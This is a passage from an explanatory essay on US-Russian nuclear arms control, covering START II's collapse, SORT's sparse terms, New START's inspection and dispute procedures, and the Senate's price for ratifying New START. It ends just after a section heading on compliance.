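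Clinton never sent the ABM agreements to the Senate, partly because he feared that senators would reject them and use the debate to attack the ABM Treaty itself. Article 9 had made START II depend on the Senate's approval of those agreements, so the treaty never took effect.

President George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences, and in December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia's Foreign Ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its signature of START II. Signing a treaty normally obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. Beyond that, START II had required little of Russia except a ban on transferring heavy ICBMs to anyone, which applied provisionally from the day of signature. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer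 Bound by START II*, called the announcement "more symbolic than substantive".

The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) records that Russia's foreign ministry blamed the United States for refusing to ratify START II. This was only partly fair, because the Senate had approved the original treaty in 1996, though never the 1997 protocol. The dispute over missile defence ended START II, but only because the Duma had already delayed ratification for years over terms that many of its members considered lopsided. If the Duma had approved the original text in 1996, the two governments could have brought it into force before the 1997 agreements were made.

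### How an announcement became a treaty

While START II was failing, the two governments were working on a much simpler replacement. On 13 November 2001, Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He saw no need for a treaty. If someone wanted the promise on paper, he said, "I'll be glad to do that", according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Putin Pledge Nuclear Cuts; Implementation Unclear*.

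Putin wanted the cuts written into a binding agreement. He had been proposing a limit of 1,500 warheads, and Russia's forces were going to shrink for lack of money whatever the United States did. Such an agreement would commit Bush's successors to shrinking the American force too. It would also show Putin's critics at home that the United States still treated Russia as an equal.

According to some reports, Russia wanted SORT to count every missile and bomber as carrying its maximum number of warheads, so that a country could lower its total only by destroying delivery vehicles. Russia also wanted an assurance that American missile defences would not undermine its forces. The United States refused both. It wanted to be able to put warheads back on missiles and bombers if conditions changed, and it did not want to pay for START I's elimination procedures. Russia dropped these demands in early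 May 2002.

The United States gave way and agreed to make SORT a legally binding treaty. Pentagon officials opposed any binding limit, but Secretary of State Colin Powell thought a treaty would help Putin. Senators Joseph Biden, a Democrat, and Jesse Helms, a Republican, insisted that the Senate vote on it. By then the administration had little to lose, because the text would not interfere with its plans.

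The United States and Russia couldn't agree on a single title for SORT. The United States reportedly avoided the word "arms" because it might imply that weapons had to be destroyed, so the English title refers only to "strategic offensive reductions". Russian grammar required a noun for the thing being reduced, so the Russian title uses "strategic offensive potentials".

A separate political declaration covered missile defence. It promised exchanges of information and visits to tests but set no limits. Bush and Putin signed SORT on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended.

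The Senate approved SORT by 95 votes to none in March 2003. The Duma postponed its vote because of the war in Iraq, then approved the treaty in May by 294 to 134, according to NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*. It had approved START II by almost the same margin, so a friendlier Duma does not explain SORT's success. The important difference was that this time the Duma did not make the treaty's entry into force depend on any action in Washington, though it again named missile defence as a possible reason for leaving the treaty.

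### What SORT left out

SORT has five articles and fewer than 500 words. Only the first article sets a limit, and it does not define the "strategic nuclear warheads" it limits. It refers to statements that Bush and Putin had made in November and December 2001. Bush's statement covered deployed warheads, which his officials took to mean those on missiles in their launchers and at bomber bases, except for a few spares. Putin had spoken of cutting strategic arms by at least a factor of three, and later of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads, without explaining how to count them. Each government could therefore count in its own way, and Russia never said publicly how it counted.

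SORT had no interim ceilings either. A country could stop reducing for several years, or even build up, as long as it had no more than 2,200 warheads on 31 December 2012. The Senate tried to compensate by requiring the president to report every year on both countries' progress, but this put no obligation on Russia.

SORT also did not require either side to destroy any missiles, bombers or warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*, when Powell was asked about stored warheads, he told the Senate, "The treaty will allow you to have as many warheads as you want." START I had not required the destruction of warheads either, but it usually did require the destruction of silos and submarine tubes. SORT let each side choose its mix of weapons, so Russia could keep its multiple-warhead ICBMs.

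The limit was due to take effect on the day the treaty expired, so neither government could break it before then, however many warheads it had. The limit would end the next day unless the two governments agreed to extend the treaty.

Either side could also leave SORT on three months' notice without giving a reason, whereas START I had required a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving. The United States had first asked for 45 days' notice and a right to exceed the limit temporarily in an emergency. It could drop both requests because SORT had no interim ceilings, so a country that wanted more warheads before the end of 2012 did not need to withdraw.

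### Borrowed inspections

SORT had no verification rules of its own, so the two governments relied on START I's data exchanges, notifications and inspections, which continued. These were useful but did not fully measure what SORT limited. START I's inspectors could confirm that a Trident missile carried no more than the eight warheads attributed to it, but might not be able to tell whether it carried four or seven, and the American total under SORT depended on the actual number.

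Both governments said they wanted to improve on SORT's limited verification. Russia favoured a formal system of inspections and data exchanges, while the United States preferred looser cooperation. A working group met four times, the last in January 2005, and then disbanded. In the Senate, an amendment that would have required American intelligence agencies to report every year on how well they could monitor Russia failed by 45 votes to 50.

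SORT also created a Bilateral Implementation Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. NTI lists two meetings in each of 2004, 2006 and 2007, where the two sides exchanged confidential briefings on their forces. Some Russian officials had hoped to use the commission to negotiate over stored warheads, but the United States never agreed. Since the treaty had so few rules, the commission had little to discuss.

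START I was due to expire in December 2009, three years before SORT's limit took effect. The two governments began discussing this gap in 2006, and some analysts suggested extending START I's monitoring rules to 2012. Russia wanted a detailed new treaty, while the Bush administration wanted to continue only some of the monitoring. They had not agreed when Bush left office, and the Obama administration then negotiated New START.

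New START did not enter into force until February 2011, fourteen months after START I expired. SORT was still in force during that gap, but it gave neither country a right to inspect the other's weapons. Each country could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

Neither side could have violated SORT's limit during the gap, because the limit did not yet apply. But if the Senate had rejected New START, the limit would have taken effect at the end of 2012 with no inspections to check it.

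### What the two sides reached

The United States reached the limit more than three years early. It had about 2,200 deployed warheads in February 2009 (Kristensen, 2009, *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early*). The official figure for May was 2,126, which Kristensen (2009, *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate*) attributed mainly to the retirement of an old type of Minuteman warhead.

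Russia never declared a total under SORT. Experts estimated that it had close to 2,600 deployed warheads in January 2010. New START's first data, from February 2011, listed 1,537, but Kristensen estimated that the treaty's counting rules left out about 860 bomber weapons. Including them gives roughly 2,400, so Russia may still have been above SORT's upper limit of 2,200 by the American method when SORT ended. That would not have been a breach, because the deadline was still almost two years away and Russia could choose its own way of counting.

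### A useful minimum or a statement of plans?

Many analysts in both countries welcomed SORT as a useful first step. A treaty carries more legal weight than a presidential announcement and outlasts the president who signs it. Negotiators finished SORT in about five months, after START II had been stuck for nine years. The Bush administration argued that the detailed rules of the Cold War were unnecessary because Russia was no longer an enemy.

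Critics replied that SORT merely wrote down what each side already intended to do. Some Russians feared that their weapons would disappear for lack of money while the United States kept its spare missiles and warheads. Some Americans regretted losing START II's ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs.

The critics' description fits the text better. SORT's ceiling was the one Bush had announced before the talks began, and the treaty gave neither side a way to show that the other had exceeded it. It is harder to judge whether the treaty changed either country's plans. It at least committed later presidents to a number, and it was the most that the Bush administration would accept in 2002. But its negotiators had relied on good relations instead of rules, and relations got worse. In 2008 the Bush administration itself agreed with Russia to develop a legally binding arrangement to follow START I.

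## How did New START verify its limits and settle disputes?

New START required each side to declare where its missiles, launchers and heavy bombers were, and to let the other side's inspectors check some of those declarations at short notice. The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) dealt with questions about how the rules applied. The whole system worked for nine years, until the two governments halted inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

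### Declarations, serial numbers and spot checks

Each government gave the other a database listing its weapons by type and location, and updated all of it every six months. Between updates, each government had to report most changes within five days. These notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchange such messages at any hour.

Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a serial number that its owner applied and was not allowed to change. New START's inspection rules, the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, required the owner to put it on the missile's first stage and repeat it on the canister or container. Each government could therefore follow an individual missile from factory to base to destruction. If inspectors found a missile whose identifier was not listed for that site, its owner had either missed a notification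 or hidden a weapon.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and repair plants, or at sites where a party had destroyed or converted weapons. Inspectors could visit only current or formerly declared sites, so each side relied on its satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, to find undeclared ones. The treaty prohibited interfering with national technical means.

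The two sides also shared a little telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The treaty allowed each side to share data on up to five launches a year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, renewed annually from 2012 to 2019, set the number at one every time.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

An American team inspecting a Russian silo missile first flew to an agreed point of entry. The Russians knew that the team was coming but not which base it wanted to see. The team leader named the base within four hours of landing. Within another hour, the base had to stop moving missiles out and keep its silo doors shut, and it could not start installing or removing reentry vehicles, the shells that contain the warheads. The Russians then had 24 hours to get the team there.

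At the base, Russian escorts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the American inspectors then chose one missile to check. So the Russians had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick.

The inspectors used a satellite positioning receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched the door open, normally from within 50 metres, and kept the rim in view while the crew worked. The simplest method was usually to lift off the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, and drive it to a nearby building. One subgroup of inspectors could look into the silo, for up to three minutes each, to confirm that the crew had removed the whole front section. The team then followed the transport vehicle to the building, which the inspectors had the right to search beforehand.

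The crew prepared the front section out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits. The crew took off the nose cone and could cover each reentry vehicle to hide its design. The inspectors had already looked at the covers and could measure the rigid ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away. Afterwards the inspectors could search the room and the space under the nose cone for reentry vehicles the crew might have removed.

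Some missiles carry objects other than warheads, such as decoys. If the escorts said an object was not nuclear, they had to prove it. They could do this with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons. They measured the background radiation twice and took the average. The threshold was this average plus four times its square root, so a background of 100 counts gave a threshold of 140. An object that measured at or below the threshold was officially non-nuclear. Random variation alone would push a non-nuclear object over the threshold less than once in ten thousand tests. Nobody pointed the detector at a reentry vehicle, because the measurement could have revealed something about the warhead inside.

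Inspectors did not need to prove that a reentry vehicle contained a real warhead, because a country that mounted dummies would only have raised its own total.

Ten inspections a year could cover only a small part of a force of several hundred missiles, but a large violation would still have been risky. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly adds a warhead to 100 of them. If the other side checks ten missiles at random, it has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the country adds a warhead to only ten missiles, the chance falls to 22 percent. In practice, some Type One inspections went to bomber bases, which would lower both figures. The inspections were much better at deterring a large violation than a small one, but a few extra warheads would have made little military difference.

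### Why New START needed less than START I

The Congressional Research Service describes New START's verification as less costly and complex than START I's. The table shows the main differences.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Types of inspection | Nine | Two |
| Warhead check | No more than the number attributed to that type | The number declared for that missile |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |
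| Missile factories | American monitors stationed at the gate of Russia's mobile-missile plant | Advance notice when a solid-fuel missile left the plant |
| Test-flight data | Shared for nearly all launches; encryption banned | One launch a year each in practice |

The count of inspection types is from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States carried out 335 inspections in START I's first seven years and Russia 243, or about 48 and 35 a year. The drop to 18 a year reduced inspection by less than it appears to, because a Type One inspection combined a warhead count with a check of the base's other weapons, two tasks that START I had split into separate inspections. American inspectors also had one country to cover instead of four.

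Much of START I's verification system existed to check limits that New START had dropped. START I used a throw-weight limit and attributed warhead numbers, and New START used neither. Both rested largely on flight tests, so under START I each side needed the other's test data.

New START also dropped START I's special limits on mobile missiles and their spares, which had given the United States a reason to count these missiles as they left the factory. This monitoring had applied only to Russia, which was glad to see it end. The American monitors left when START I expired in December 2009. The United States lost a source of information about Russian missile production and design, but it did not need that information to verify the new limits.

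### How much can a state afford to show?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections that confirm a country is complying may also reveal how its rival could attack it. A deal works only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring state too great a military advantage.

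They express this in a model in which one state might arm secretly and another tries to detect it. Arming costs *k* in each period and has a probability *p* of succeeding, in which case everyone finds out. If it does not succeed, the other state still detects the attempt with probability *d*. *S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal without inspections is possible if

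[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose from being caught, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, with the invented values *p* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, the expected gain is 4, and the deal holds only if *d* is at least one third.

If satellites and spies can provide that chance of detection, the two states need no inspectors. Otherwise the arming state has to open itself to monitoring, which raises the chance of detection (*d*) but may also improve its rival's prospects in a war. If the rival would gain too much, no level of access is acceptable to both states.

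Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. They reached no agreement on military aircraft, which civilian aircraft factories could also produce. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, once each side could count the other's silos by satellite.

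The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, needed inspectors because many of the missiles were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it would not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. It also allowed a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

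New START's inspections fit the theory well. The covers, the 15-minute limit and the restrictions on neutron detectors let inspectors count warheads while learning little else. The treaty also kept the locations of individual launchers, site diagrams and identifiers out of public view.

The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest, because each government judges for itself how dangerous an inspection would be. In the INF talks, Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they decided their military was hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also claim that inspections threaten its security.

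### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

The BCC consisted of two delegations, each led by a commissioner. It had to meet at least twice a year unless the two governments agreed otherwise, and either could ask for a session. It usually met in Geneva. *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) shows the two heads of delegation, Ambassador John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing that year's telemetry decision there. The commission had no chairman with a casting vote and no outside arbitrator, so it could decide only what both governments agreed to.

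The Bilateral Consultative Commission's discussions were confidential. After its ten-day fifteenth session in April 2018, the State Department said only that the delegations had continued to discuss "practical issues", according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. Secrecy made it easier for the delegations to discuss weapons frankly and retreat from a position, but outsiders had little way to judge whether a complaint was serious.

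The commission could change the treaty's Protocol and annexes without a new ratification, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, presented such technical changes as normal practice in arms control. They could make the existing limits work better, but changing the treaty's three ceilings required a treaty amendment, which both countries would have had to ratify.

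The Bilateral Consultative Commission concluded eight numbered agreements between 2012 and 2017, starting with *Agreement Number 1* (2012) on demonstrating telemetry equipment. Another 2012 agreement required the shared data to cover a test flight from first-stage ignition to the command separating the mechanism that releases the warheads, so the data did not show the release itself. A third allowed each side to buy the other's playback equipment, and listed the American equipment down to the keyboard and mouse.

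One rule required a submarine missile's identifier to appear "directly on" its launcher, which was a problem because the launcher is a tube inside the hull. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) record the solution, a sign on a stand or cone beside the hatch.

Another concerned the covers on Trident II missiles. From 2014, the Americans had to let Russian inspectors watch them measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The average of two measurements had to be within three centimetres of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the type of cover. This confirmed that the cover was fitted the same way as in an American demonstration in 2005. START I was still in force then, so the issue had apparently outlasted that treaty.

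In April 2017 the two sides revised the rules for radiation detectors. Each could now seal the cases that carried an inspecting team's detectors, and a detector that could measure anything besides neutrons had to leave the country. Other kinds of radiation can reveal more about a warhead's materials and design, so the rule traded some transparency for security. That October they moved the next data update to 5 February 2018 so that it would show each side's forces on the treaty's deadline.

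The commission did much worse when the two governments disagreed about what the treaty required. It never settled the dispute over converted American submarine tubes and bombers, although the question was arguably technical. To settle it, either the United States had to do further work on its weapons or Russia had to accept conversions it considered reversible, and neither was willing.

START I's equivalent was the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. It met when a party asked, with no minimum number of sessions. The Lisbon Protocol expanded it from two countries to five, and an agreement took effect only once all five had consented. Until then, the countries that had consented could observe an agreement if it did not alter rights and obligations under the treaty.

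The START I commission also had some influence over warhead totals. If a country built a missile with a fundamentally new kind of front section, the commission had to decide whether START I's 40 percent rule for attributing warheads applied. The BCC had no such task, which probably helped the two governments avoid some arguments, but it was no better than its predecessor at overcoming a refusal by one side.

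### The breakdown after 2020

Inspections stopped in the spring of 2020 by mutual agreement, according to Liang and Kimball's *New START on the Brink* (2026). Data exchanges and notifications continued. The BCC met for the last time in October 2021, and four months later Russia invaded Ukraine.

In August 2022, as the United States tried to restart inspections, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. The treaty allowed such exemptions in exceptional cases. Russia argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would prevent its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. The two governments planned to discuss this at a BCC session in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the session shortly before it was due to begin.

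In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and refusing to meet in the commission, which was supposed to settle disputes. The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the ceilings. The treaty gave the United States no way to make Russia attend the commission's meetings.

President Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia gave formal notice a week later. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if British and French nuclear weapons became part of arms control talks. New START allowed a party to withdraw but had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. Russia said it would still respect the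 ceilings.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains part of this. Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Inspections that were tolerable in 2019 could look much more dangerous during a war in which the United States was supplying Ukraine with weapons and intelligence. The theory does less to explain why Russia also stopped the data exchanges and notifications, which it had kept up through the first year of the war. Putin's conditions suggest he was also using the treaty to put pressure on the United States.

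In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States based its judgment about the possible excess on national technical means, since it had no inspectors in Russia. Those means are poorly suited to showing whether a missile carries three warheads or four.

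Even the full system might have missed a small, brief excess, because each side reported its warhead total only twice a year and inspectors looked at few missiles. But before the suspension, American officials could have compared their own estimate with a Russian declaration, sent inspectors to a base they had doubts about and asked for an explanation in the BCC, none of which they could do by 2024.

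## What did the US Senate ask for in return for approving New START?

Republican senators mainly wanted a long-term commitment to rebuild the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear warheads, and assurances that New START would not restrict missile defence. President Obama promised to seek more than $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex. The Senate then approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against it.

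### The votes Obama needed

New START needed a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. By late 2010 the Senate had 56 Democrats and two independents, so Obama needed at least nine Republicans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*.

Republicans set out their terms before the treaty was signed. In December 2009, 41 senators, including all 40 Republicans, wrote to Obama calling for an upgrade of the American arsenal, CBS News reported. That was seven more than the 34 needed to block a treaty.

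Kyl, the second-ranking Senate Republican, led the bargaining. He had organised the defeat of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and many colleagues were ready to follow his judgment on New START. The White House had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010, according to Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a study of how presidents get arms treaties approved.

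### How the promise grew to $85 billion

Kyl wrote section 1251 of the defence authorisation act that Obama signed in October 2009, according to *Recalling the Senate Review of New START* (McKeon, 2019). McKeon coordinated the administration's campaign for the treaty. Section 1251 required the president to give Congress a plan, with a ten-year budget, for modernising the warheads, the weapons complex and the delivery vehicles. The plan was due when the treaty went to the Senate, so that senators could judge the two together. The text of the section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*, also records Congress's view that the treaty should not limit missile defence.

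In February 2010 the administration requested $7 billion, an increase of nearly 10 percent, for the next year's weapons work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads. The Washington Times (2010) reported that in March, Kyl and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, warned Obama that full funding could have "a significant impact" on the Senate's view of the treaty.

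Obama sent the treaty and the first ten-year plan to Congress on 13 May. The plan included $80 billion for the weapons complex, about $10 billion more than previously planned, and well over $100 billion for delivery systems.

Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections. On 16 November, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty before the new members arrived. "The price for New START just went up", a Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association. The administration's revised plan, the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), dated the next day, added $4.1 billion for 2012 to 2016. Its yearly figures for 2011 to 2020 add up to between $85.4 billion and $86.2 billion.

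The total was a range because the designs for two large buildings, a uranium plant in Tennessee and a plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos, were less than half finished. Together the two could cost anywhere from $7.9 billion to $12.3 billion. Some of the new money had little to do with weapons, including about $1.1 billion over the five years for the rising cost of contractors' pensions.

Obama decided to seek a vote in December without Kyl's support. He kept the spending offer open and looked for other Republicans.

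### The letters and the resolution

Four senior members of the Appropriations Committee, two from each party, wrote to Obama on 16 December. They supported both the treaty and the spending plan, and asked him to request the full amount in future budgets. They also asked him to treat the money as defence spending if he limited other parts of the budget. Obama agreed on 20 December and promised that his administration would pursue the programs "for as long as I am President".

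Obama had written to McConnell two days earlier that New START placed no limits on American missile defence programs, and that he planned to deploy all four phases of a new system in Europe. The Congressional Record reprints the letters under the heading *New START Treaty*, with a speech by Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican who had signed the appropriators' letter. Alexander announced that he would vote for the treaty, and said he wanted the money so that a smaller arsenal would not become "a collection of wet matches". Five more Republicans quickly followed him.

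The Senate could not change the treaty's text without Russia's agreement, and it rejected the amendments that would have changed it. Senators instead put their demands in the resolution of ratification, which bound the American president but not Russia. The main demands below are from the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010).

| Subject | What the president had to do |
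|---|---|
| Weapons complex | If Congress provided less than the ten-year plan required, report within 60 days on how to fix the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty |
| The two new buildings | Certify that he intended to speed up their design and then request full funding |
| Delivery systems | Certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, ICBMs and missile submarines |
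| Missile defence | Certify, and tell Russia, that the United States would keep improving its defences, and that this would not justify Russia's withdrawal |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Certify that the United States would seek talks with Russia within a year |

Most of these conditions required only a statement of intent, and the Senate could not force later Congresses to provide the money. The reporting rule was stronger, because a president would have to reconsider the treaty whenever funding fell short.

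The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast and received 71, from all 58 Democrats and independents and 13 Republicans. John McCain voted no even though the Senate had accepted a version of his amendment on missile defence.

Obama might well have lost the vote if he had waited. Three of the 13 Republicans, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, left the Senate in January. The other ten and the new Senate's 53 Democrats and independents would have given him only 63 votes.

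Senators had this leverage only once, because the two presidents could extend New START without another vote, as they did in 2021.

Russia's parliament attached its own conditions. The day after the Senate vote, Duma speaker Boris Gryzlov said Russia could ratify the treaty "tomorrow" if the Senate's conditions did not change the core text, according to The Moscow Times (2010), but the Duma took another month. The Russian ratification law listed American missile defences that significantly weakened Russia's nuclear forces as grounds for withdrawal, and called for Russia to maintain and modernize those forces. Unlike the Duma's conditions on START II, these did not require the United States to act before the treaty could take effect.

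### What happened to the money

Two days after New START entered into force, Obama's (2011) *Memorandum on the Report on the United States Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* ordered annual updates to the spending plan. Congress also requires the president, under the U.S. Code's *Strategic delivery systems*, to certify each year whether funding for new bombers, missiles and submarines at least matches the November 2010 plan.

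A 2011 law limiting federal spending slowed the promised increases in weapons spending, and in 2012 the administration postponed the Los Alamos building, which it later abandoned. This did not break the Senate's condition, which had only required Obama to certify what he intended at the time. McKeon reports that the NNSA's weapons budget still grew by more than 60 percent from 2010 to 2019, and he expected the ten-year total to exceed the original promise.

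The cost of the nuclear forces as a whole has risen much further. The Congressional Budget Office's latest estimate, *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), puts the total at $946 billion over ten years. The office's estimate for 2017 to 2026 was $400 billion, going by the figures in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*.

The $946 billion is more than five times the total in Obama's May 2010 plan, but the figures are not directly comparable. Neither is adjusted for inflation, and the later one includes $129 billion for likely cost overruns. The Pentagon also spent the 2010s mostly designing replacements for its submarines, missiles and bombers, and it is now buying them. The Congressional Budget Office attributes $309 billion to modernizing delivery systems and their weapons, and $72 billion to modernizing the laboratories and factories that were the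 focus of Kyl's bargaining.

### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues use New START to examine the old idea that only a hawk such as Richard Nixon could have made peace with China. They argue that a dovish president can also get an arms treaty approved but has to make more concessions at home, usually by spending more on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. They call these extra concessions a "ratification premium".

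Their argument rests on a mathematical model. Each American politician judges a level of military spending by

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of American resources spent on the military, and *f* is the share of its own resources that the rival spends on its military. The first term is what remains for other uses. The second is America's share of whatever the two states are competing over, multiplied by *g*, the value the politician places on it. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

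Suppose the United States spends 20 percent of its resources on the military and its rival spends 10 percent. A hawk with *g* = 0.9 is content with 20 percent. If the rival cut its spending to 4 percent, the hawk would prefer about 15 percent. A dove with *g* = 0.4 would like to cut American spending to 10 percent even if the rival cut nothing.

A dovish president has trouble persuading senators who don't know whether the rival will keep its word, because a dove might sign the treaty even if it were unsafe. A hawk would sign only a safe treaty, so a hawk's signature is good evidence that the treaty is safe. These senators therefore look to a colleague who specialises in defence and is more hawkish than they are.

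The president can win that specialist's support with a concession, such as a larger weapons budget. The other senators know about the concession but can still learn from the endorsement, because the specialist would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty. A modest concession therefore suggests that the treaty is safe.

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. In the first pair, the Senate approved Nixon's SALT I interim agreement by 88 votes to 2. Nixon promised the military new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. For SALT II, Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, demanded that Jimmy Carter increase defence spending by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, instead of the planned 3 percent. Carter had moved to about 4 percent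 when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and he gave up on a vote. In the second pair, the Senate approved SORT unanimously with almost no concessions from George W. Bush, while Obama needed the modernization package for New START.

The pattern fits the theory, but four cases can't show that the president's reputation caused it. Both Democratic treaties came later than the Republican ones and faced worse conditions. Carter's ratification campaign coincided with several international crises. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, American politics was more polarized, and New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine. In the model, partisan hostility and hawkishness are also interchangeable, so it can't show whether Republicans distrusted Obama's judgment or wanted to deny him a success.

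Kyl's behaviour also fits the model poorly. In the model, the specialist gets the concession in return for an endorsement, but Kyl got most of what he wanted on spending and then opposed the treaty. Obama had to find another endorser for the same package, Bob Corker of Tennessee.

### Did the money buy the treaty?

The best evidence that the modernization money secured the treaty's approval comes from the senators' own statements. The treaty would have failed if seven of its supporters had switched sides, and five of them had raised modernization. Alexander and Thad Cochran had linked the treaty to the money in their letter to Obama. Corker had said in November that he could not support reductions without adequate attention to modernization. Johnny Isakson of Georgia named modernization and missile defence as "the two contentious points" in the Congressional Record (2010). Joseph Lieberman,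 an independent, had also made his vote conditional on modernization. Alexander's announcement probably influenced other senators.

Money was one influence among several. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, gave much of the credit to Senator Richard Lugar, the Democratic leaders and the former Republican officials who backed the treaty. Military leaders also supported it.

The United States would probably have spent much of the money without a treaty. A bipartisan commission had warned in 2009 that the weapons complex was deteriorating, and the administration requested its first large increase before Obama signed New START. Linton Brooks, a former head of the NNSA, said of that budget, "I'd have killed for that", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments* notes that the NNSA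 maintained that even a much smaller stockpile would not make the complex cheaper. The submarines and missiles were also ageing.

Section 1251 and the letter from 41 senators both came before the first increase, so its timing doesn't settle the question. The administration may have raised its request partly because it expected to need Republican votes. Obama also indicated that the May plan would spend more than he would have preferred.

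The promise was probably necessary to get the treaty approved, but the bargaining can account for at most about $15 billion of the $85 billion. The May plan added about $10 billion and the November revision about $5 billion, and some of that $15 billion covered pensions and rising building costs. The senators also got a public commitment that made it harder for Obama to cut the programs later.

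## Would the arsenals have shrunk without the treaties?

The arsenals would have shrunk without the treaties, though probably by less. Many of the weapons were old, Russia could not afford to replace them all, and the Cold War was over. START I and New START made some of the cuts larger, while SORT changed very little.

### The sceptical claim

Both arsenals shrank, but sceptics doubt that the treaties were the cause. They argue that ageing missiles, lost factories, smaller budgets and the end of the Cold War had already determined how many weapons each side would keep, and that the negotiators set ceilings to match.

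Norris and Cochran (1990), of the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, made this case in *Making A Virtue of Necessity* a year before Bush and Gorbachev signed START I. They examined the age of the weapons each side would have to give up. The Minuteman II missiles had entered service between 1966 and 1969, so a thirty-year life would end at about the time the cuts fell due. The Navy already planned to retire its 23 remaining older missile submarines between 1994 and 1999. According to testimony to a House committee, START was "entirely consistent with our plans" for them.

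The argument was weaker for the Soviet Union, which had to give up more and newer weapons than the United States. Its SS-11 missiles dated from 1966, and their number had already fallen from more than 1,000 to 360. But the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had entered service between 1975 and 1980, and the Soviet Union had been upgrading them until very recently.

Some of the retirements already under way also resulted from arms control. Norris and Cochran note that the Soviet Union had withdrawn SS-17s to stay within the SALT ceilings. A government's retirement plans are therefore an imperfect guide to what it would have done without treaties.

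### Why good compliance proves little

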